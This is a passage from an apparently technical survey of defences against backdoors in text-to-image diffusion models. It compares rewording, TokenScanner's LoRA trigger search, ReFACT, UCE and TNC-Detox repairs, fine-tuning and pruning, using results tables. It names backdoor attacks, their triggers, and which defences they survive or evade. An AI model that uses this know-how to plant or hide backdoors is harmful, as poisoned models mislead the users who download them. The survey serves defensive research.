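| VillanDiffusion | "latte coffee" | 99% | 28% |
| VillanDiffusion | "mignneko" | 100% | 30% |
| Textual inversion | "beautiful car" | 100% | 0% |
| Textual inversion | "[V]" | 100% | 0% |

The results for the retrained encoder don't show that rewording works, because the dictionary alone could have removed those triggers. The textual inversion attack, in which "beautiful car" produces a chow chow (a breed of dog), is a better test. A small change in wording was enough to avoid that backdoor, because the attack had moved the embedding of the exact phrase towards that of the dog, while similar phrases such as "beautiful automobile" had stayed near their old positions.

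FID improved in all six tests, for example from 41.36 to 31.25 for the retrained encoder, and Chew and colleagues conclude from this that the defence does little harm to the prompt's meaning. But FID doesn't measure whether a reworded prompt still produces what the user asked for. Misspelling the name of a person or an unusual place could easily change the picture.

They did not test EvilEdit or TWIST. A misspelling would probably disrupt EvilEdit's trigger, "beautiful cat", but a synonym might not, because the edit also affects words whose embeddings resemble the trigger's. Rewording is least promising against SemBD, whose backdoor worked with all 100 new descriptions of the trigger scene.

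### Searching a LoRA for its trigger

With any of these prompt defences, the tester still doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor. For LoRAs, Liu and Zhang search for one directly. A LoRA file contains only its changes to the base model, so the tester has ΔW without subtracting the base model's weights. Their main method, TokenScanner, puts every token in CLIP's vocabulary into four short templates, such as "a photo of {token}", and scores each one as described earlier. It generates no images and takes 0.4 seconds for a LoRA that changes only the U-Net, or 3.4 seconds if it also scans the text encoder.

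They expect the trigger to stand out because it appears again and again in the attacker's training data. In simplified form, training changes a key or value projection by

ΔW ≈ −η (Σᵢ δᵢ) h_trᵀ

where h_tr is the trigger's typical embedding, δᵢ is the error signal from training example i, and η is the learning rate. When another token with embedding h passes through the layer, the change in its key or value is proportional to the dot product h_tr · h. The same dot product appears in EvilEdit's formula. The trigger gets a strong response, and tokens with similar embeddings get part of it.

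TokenScanner judges a LoRA's changes to the U-Net by dividing the sum of the five highest token scores by the sum of the twenty highest. The result ranges from 0.25, when all twenty scores are equal, to 1, when only the top five tokens respond. For the text encoder, it uses the largest shift in any token's embedding. The program flags the LoRA if its result is higher than the results for 90% of a reference set of harmless LoRAs.

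Liu and Zhang tested TokenScanner on 840 backdoored LoRAs, 120 for each of seven kinds of attack, and 840 popular harmless ones from sharing sites. It caught 96.55% of the backdoored LoRAs and wrongly flagged 10.95% of the harmless ones. A stricter threshold lowered false alarms to 5.24%, but detection also fell, to 84.29%. TokenScanner caught all the LoRA versions of Struppek and colleagues' attack and all 120 from an attack that edits an existing LoRA's weights without training, but only 80% of VillanDiffusion's LoRAs.

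If one LoRA in 1,000 on a sharing site had a backdoor, only about one alarm in 114 would be correct. These false alarms are more manageable than false alarms on prompts, because each file needs only one scan and the scanner lists candidate triggers to test. It ranked the trigger, or part of it, first for 89.40% of the backdoored LoRAs and in the top five for 99.40%. A person can check an alarm by typing the top five candidates into prompts and looking at the pictures.

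Neighbouring tokens can activate the backdoor too. If the trigger is "fashion", "fashionable" may also get a high score. Liu and Zhang report that most fragments and neighbours of the triggers they examined could produce the target, but they give no rate. A tester therefore has more chances to find the backdoor, but rewording is less reliable because a synonym may be one of the neighbours.

Trigger phrases are harder to search for because TokenScanner tries one token at a time. In the reported rankings, finding any one token of a phrase counts as success, but a tester who finds "cool" still has to work out that the full trigger is "cool car". EvilEdit's whitelist could make the search even harder, since it keeps the effect on "beautiful" and "cat" small when they appear separately. Liu and Zhang tested EvilEdit only with the version of their method that scores whole prompts, not with the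 vocabulary search.

The scanner also had trouble with the trigger "pass=9071" when testing moved from Stable Diffusion v1.5 to two newer models, Hunyuan-DiT and SANA. High scores spread to more than 900 neighbouring tokens, so the top five no longer stood out. Using the top 1,000 instead restored detection to 100%, but a tester who doesn't know the trigger wouldn't know to make that change.

### Editing out a known trigger

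Once the tester knows the trigger, they can try to repair the model with the same kind of edit that attackers use. Wang and colleagues edited 16 known triggers so that the model would treat each one like an empty prompt. Eight were from retrained encoders and eight from VillanDiffusion, with 100 triggered prompts for each. They compared ReFACT, which edits one layer of the text encoder, with UCE, which edits the cross-attention projections.

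ReFACT reduced the average success rate from 97% to 1%. It also raised the pictures' CLIP similarity to those from prompts without the trigger from 0.52 to 0.85. UCE reduced the success rate to 20% but left the similarity almost unchanged at 0.53. It stopped all eight character triggers but still produced bad pictures. Wang and colleagues suggest that a meaningless token is easier to isolate in the text encoder than in cross-attention.

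ReFACT worked on VillanDiffusion even though that backdoor is in the U-Net. The repaired text encoder no longer gives the trigger the embedding that activates the backdoor. The altered U-Net weights remain, so another phrase that produces a similar embedding might still activate the backdoor.

This method is much less effective when the trigger is a phrase or sentence. In *Backdoor Sentinel*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared ReFACT and UCE with their own repair method, TNC-Detox, on Stable Diffusion v1.4. The table shows the attack's success rate, with FID for clean prompts in brackets. Here FID compares the pictures with those of a clean model, so the scores aren't comparable with FID scores based on photographs.

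| Attack | Before repair | ReFACT | UCE | TNC-Detox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, one-token trigger | 100% (39.3) | 0.5% (39.4) | 0.8% (128.5) | 0% (43.5) |
| BadT2I, sentence trigger | 100% (41.2) | 74.5% (41.2) | 0.1% (46.7) | 0% (46.6) |
| EvilEdit | 46.8% (36.3) | 37.3% (36.8) | 0.6% (112.4) | 4% (44.4) |
| Personalisation | 92.9% (54.8) | 81.7% (54.8) | 91.4% (73.3) | 2% (35.1) |

In this test, EvilEdit's backdoor produced zebras when a prompt contained the trigger "beautiful dog". UCE almost eliminated the zebras but badly damaged pictures from clean prompts. It also couldn't restore the trigger's original meaning, because it made the phrase equivalent to an empty prompt. An edit that targets the clean model's keys and values for "beautiful dog" would make more sense, but a defender who has the clean matrices can copy them back instead.

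### Retraining on a clean model's pictures

TNC-Detox needs one triggered prompt but doesn't need to know which words are the trigger. It first looks for unusual jumps in the noise that the model predicts at neighbouring denoising steps:

TNC_t = mean squared difference between the predictions at steps t and t − 1

The program flags a prompt if this value is much higher than for clean prompts at any step it checks. The repair will take place at the steps with unusual values. This detector averaged 86.1% accuracy over five attacks, but only 74.4% on EvilEdit.

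A language model then adds descriptions before or after the flagged prompt to make 100 longer versions. It leaves the original text intact, so the trigger stays in every one. A trusted clean model and the suspect model each generate a picture for every version. The repair trains the suspect model on the unusual steps with the loss

‖ε_θ(x_clean) − ε‖² + 0.1 × cos(ε_θ(x_clean), ε_θ(x_poison))

Here ε is the true noise, and ε_θ(x_clean) and ε_θ(x_poison) are the suspect model's predictions for noisy versions of the clean and the backdoored picture. The first term trains the model to draw the clean picture despite the trigger. The second pushes the two predictions apart so that the model stops generating the backdoored picture. With the first term alone, the backdoor's average success rate after repair was 39.2%, compared with 1.5% for the full method. The training takes 50 steps, or about three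 minutes on an A100 GPU.

This repair needs a trusted clean model, which limits where it is useful. If the suspect file is labelled as plain Stable Diffusion v1.4, a defender who has the real v1.4 can use that instead. The repair makes more sense for a fine-tune with abilities worth keeping, but training on pictures from plain v1.4 could weaken those abilities. The personalisation results fit this concern, because the repaired model's pictures moved closer to the clean model's. That shift helps remove a backdoor, but it would also make an anime model worse at drawing anime.

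Wang and colleagues did not test the method on a backdoored text encoder, where it could have a more basic problem. An encoder backdoored by retraining gives a triggered boat prompt almost the same embedding as a prompt for Rick Astley. If the U-Net learned to draw boats from that embedding, it would probably also draw boats when asked for Rick Astley. Replacing the encoder avoids this problem.

### Fine-tuning and pruning

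Ordinary fine-tuning is a poor repair when the defender doesn't know the trigger. EvilEdit's backdoor survived the fine-tuning on Pokémon pictures described earlier. Wang and colleagues say that training lasted 1,500 steps, but the horizontal axis of their graph runs to 15,000. The text may be missing a zero, in which case the backdoor survived ten times as many steps as stated, or it may describe an early point on the graph. The vertical axis starts at 70%, so the plotted success rates presumably never fell below that.

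Chen and colleagues found that SemBD's success rate also stayed above 90% when they fine-tuned on the Pokémon pictures, whether they trained all the weights or only a LoRA. TokenScanner's approximation may explain this. Under it, training changes a projection mainly in the directions of the words in the captions, so captions about Pokémon are unlikely to have much effect on a cat chasing a butterfly.

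Training on the trigger's own subject can interfere more with the backdoor, as the dog LoRAs did with TWIST. But in Li and colleagues' test, TWIST's success rate ranged from 0 to 97.4% depending on the dog LoRA, so a defender can't rely on such training even after guessing the subject.

Pruning sets a share of the model's weights to zero in the hope that the backdoor depends on weights the model doesn't otherwise need. Chen and colleagues tried it on SemBD in Stable Diffusion v1.5:

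| Weights pruned | Backdoor success | FID | CLIP score, clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 23.83 | 25.32 |
| 30% | 97% | 27.26 | 23.23 |
| 40% | 63% | 29.52 | 21.89 |
| 50% | 0% | 47.53 | 17.36 |

No level of pruning removed the backdoor while keeping the pictures good. Pruning half the weights removed the backdoor but ruined the pictures, which scored 17.36. That is about halfway between the scores of an unrelated picture and a normal one. The unrelated score is 9.63, measured by comparing the clean model's pictures with the text of the backdoor's target. The pruned model may fail to draw the astronaut because it can no longer draw much of anything.

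### Which attacks each method covers

The table shows how each method applies to the three ways of implanting a backdoor through the text route. "Untested" means the studies described here report no result for that combination.

| Check or repair | Retrained text encoder | One encoder layer edited | Cross-attention projections edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with official weights | Exposes it | Exposes it | Exposes it |
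| Clean text encoder | Removes it | Removes it | Leaves it in place |
| Character filter | Blocks unusual characters | Blocks unusual characters | Blocks unusual characters |
| Rewording | No evidence beyond the character filter | Untested | EvilEdit untested; SemBD survives paraphrase |
| TokenScanner | Caught all LoRA versions | Untested | EvilEdit and SemBD untested as LoRAs |
| ReFACT on a known trigger | 0% success afterwards | Untested | EvilEdit: 46.8% to 37.3% |
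| TNC-Detox | Untested | Untested | EvilEdit: 46.8% to 4% |
| Adding LoRAs or fine-tuning | 50–81% success remains, on average | 64–88% remains, on average | Up to 80% or 90% remains for EvilEdit; over 90% for SemBD |
| Pruning | Untested | Untested | Removes SemBD but ruins the pictures |
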